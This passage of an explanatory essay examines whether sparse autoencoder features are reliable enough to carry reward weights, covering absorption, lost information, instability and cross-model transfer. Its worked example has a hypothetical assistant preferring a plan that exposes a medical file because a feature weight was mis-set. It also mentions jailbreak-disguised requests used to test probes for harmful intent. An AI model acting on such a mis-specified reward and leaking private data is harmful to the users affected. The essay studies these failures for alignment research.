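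Suppose someone gives blue things a weight of +2 and squares a weight of −1. The larger autoencoder has no separate features for blue and square, so its "blue square" feature needs a weight of +1. A reader who saw only that weight would not know that being square counts against an object. But because the finer list has a weight for every combination, it can also express values that aren't separable.

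### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

A general feature can also fail to activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as strong as the general feature usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on whether the model named the right first letter.

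Absorption also happens because training rewards having few active features. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" can also represent the starting letter, and the separate "starts with S" feature can stay inactive. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption improves the training score in a simple case where one feature occurs only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more features or fewer active at once.

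Suppose the assistant's autoencoder has one feature that people label "private data exposed" and another for exposed medical files. The second has absorbed the medical cases, so the first doesn't fire on them. The designers put −5 on the first feature and 0 on the second because they think the first already covers medical files.

| What the plan exposes | "Private data exposed" | "Medical file exposed" | Intended score | Actual score |
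|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A phone number | 1 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| A medical file | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |

A plan that fully meets the request in two hours but exposes a medical file now scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the assistant prefers it to plan B, which scores −0.2. To find the mistake, the designers would have to look for exposures of private data that fail to activate the first feature. Examples that do activate it would not reveal the mistake, since all of them are exposures of private data.

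The mistake comes from choosing weights by label. If the designers instead calculated the weights from an existing reward model, the medical feature would correctly get the same weight as "private data exposed", −5, because its direction includes the direction for private data. But if someone later changed the weight on "private data exposed" to −8, the penalty for exposing a medical file would still be 5.

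Ghosh and colleagues report that more training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, seems to help more. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who are otherwise sceptical about sparse autoencoders, credit it with substantial progress on both absorption and unwanted combinations.

### What the features leave out

The autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues compared leave between 11% and 17% of the variation in GPT-2's activity unexplained. Whether this matters depends on what the unexplained part contains. One way to find out is to train one probe to detect a concept from the features and another to detect it from the raw activity, then compare how well they do.

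*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Some were trained on the raw activity of Gemma 2 9B using five standard methods, and others on up to 128 autoencoder features. When the probe that did best on a validation set was chosen for each task, adding the feature probes to the options changed the choice in 14 tasks and slightly lowered average performance on new examples. The feature probes also brought no overall benefit when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

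More encouragingly, a single feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences helped reveal errors in a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a classifier using only this feature matched the vote more often than a probe on the raw activity did. The autoencoder was trained without the labels, so its feature was less likely to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. This could be useful when human judges reward answers that match their mistaken beliefs, though the feature did no better than the probe overall.

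Smith and colleagues tested whether probes could detect that a user intends harm, a concept developers might well want to give a weight. They trained the probes on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested them on other datasets and new jailbreaks. A probe on the model's raw activity scored 0.999 on the new data. No single feature separated even the training examples well. Probes using about 20 features worked well on the training data and similar requests, but distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap between the feature probes and the raw-activity probe.

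They also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. These did almost as well as probes on the original activity when tested on data like the training set, but scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data. The reconstruction therefore lacked some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar requests. After these and other disappointing results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, though it still found them useful for spotting flaws in datasets.

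The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objects that probing doesn't show whether an autoencoder has divided the activity correctly. Even with a perfect list of concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them might not generalise better than one that uses everything. This is a fair reason not to judge autoencoders by the experiment. But the loss in reconstruction doesn't depend on using only a few features, and a weight can't apply to information that the features don't contain.

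### New text, further training and other models

Some features stop working when text is translated. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that identified the phrase "living room" in English text with a score of 0.99. On French translations its score fell to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase. If the assistant's feature for private data had the same limitation, its weight of −5 would not protect French-speaking users.

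Directions found without an autoencoder can change too. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked directions that correlate with concepts such as factuality. A model could represent information as factual at the start of a simulated conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Its representation of general information unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same. A weight on a factuality direction could therefore reward different claims at different points in a conversation.

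Further training causes another kind of change. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, followed five generations of models, each trained on text from the one before, and compared them with models trained on real text. The original autoencoder became steadily worse at reconstructing the models' activity. Retraining it on each generation largely fixed the reconstruction, but information useful for the test tasks was spread over more features. A developer who checked only the reconstruction would miss this and might keep a weight on a feature that had become a poorer guide to its concept.

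Features that survive one kind of change may not survive another. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that rarely active features survived much better than common ones when researchers removed some of a model's internal connections. But in the repeated training runs by Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable features were on average rarer than stable ones.

The evidence on moving features between models is more encouraging. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a shared space into which researchers can translate the activity of different language models. A single autoencoder trained on four models in this space left 13–15% of the variation unexplained. On a fifth model, OLMo, it left 11% unexplained without any retraining. The researchers also compared which inputs activated the same feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap across 590 candidate features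 was 0.57, which means that two lists of 100 inputs would share about 73. This overlap suggests that the features represent related concepts, but a weight on the same feature could still have different effects in different models.

Shared features would be less surprising if models were converging on similar representations. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that they are, because more capable models approach the same statistical picture of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for similarity between models overwhelming. But it adds that the link between similarity and performance appears on only one measure of similarity, based on whether models represent the same inputs as most alike.

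In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that many similarity scores rise simply because models are larger. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Different models still represented the same inputs as close neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours differed.

Weights depend on the distances between a feature's values. Suppose one model represents the harm in three plans as 0, 1 and 3, and another represents it as 0, 1 and 10. Each plan has the same nearest neighbour in both models. But with a weight of −1 on harm and +5 for completing the task, the third plan scores 2 in the first model and −5 in the second. Corresponding concepts are easier to find when models share the same nearest neighbours, but someone still has to set the weights again for each model.

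### Whether the right subspace is enough

A defender of learned features can reply that two different lists of features can express the same values in a weighted sum, as long as both lists span the same subspace. The subspace is the set of all directions that one can build by combining the features in a list.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide evidence that many unstable features differ in this way. Few of the features reappeared in other runs, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. The researchers then reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but divided it differently each time, so a typical feature in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it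 accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

The mathematics supports the defender. As in Lang and Forré's linear translation, the weights can change along with the features. If a new list of features g comes from the old list f by an invertible matrix A, so that g = Af, then weights of (A⁻¹)ᵀw on g give every situation the same value as w did on f. For example, take the assistant's weights of +3 on "request met" and −5 on "private data exposed", and leave out the time spent. Suppose a second autoencoder finds the sum and the difference of these features instead:

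g₁ = met + exposed

g₂ = met − exposed

Weights of −1 on g₁ and +4 on g₂ give the same values. A plan that meets the request and exposes data has g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 0, so its score is (−1 × 2) + (4 × 0) = −2, the same as 3 − 5.

The list of weights is no longer readable. The weight of −1 on g₁ might be misread as a dislike of meeting requests. A plan that meets the request and exposes nothing now has two active features instead of one. Raising the penalty for exposure from 5 to 8 now requires changing both weights, to −2.5 and +5.5, instead of just one.

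Absorption fits the same pattern. If every exposed medical file is also exposed private data, the two absorbed features are a linear rearrangement of the original two, so giving each a weight of −5 restores the intended values. The designers went wrong by keeping the old weights after the features had changed.

Real autoencoders are not related this neatly, because each has its own rule for which features to set to zero. The argument works best for values that are a weighted sum of the model's activity, because two good autoencoders reconstruct that activity in nearly the same way. It is less secure for SARM, which applies its weights to the feature strengths themselves. The argument also assumes that the weights are known. When there are too few comparisons to determine them, training methods often favour small weights or few nonzero ones, and the resulting weights depend on how the features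 divide the subspace.

The subspace must also contain everything that matters and remain stable. The probes for harmful intent suggest that reconstructions lose some relevant information. Gupte and colleagues found more favourable results, since the information remained available across the whole list of features even as individual ones became less useful. Developers could recover the values by refitting the weights, but they would need new comparisons or a reliable translation.

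If only the subspace matters, there is little reason to use a sparse autoencoder. A probe on the raw activity takes less compute and, in the experiments on harmful intent, is more accurate. The argument for learned features is that people can read and edit the weight on each one, which requires the individual features to be reliable.

Some features may be stable enough to carry values. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activity about as well as an ordinary autoencoder and was much more reproducible. Developers could put readable weights on features like these and leave the rest of the activity to an unlabelled probe. They would still need to check that the stable features include the concepts they care about. Unstable features are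 active less than half as often as stable ones, so a concept that rarely appears in the autoencoder's training text, as a leak of private data may, could be among the unstable ones.
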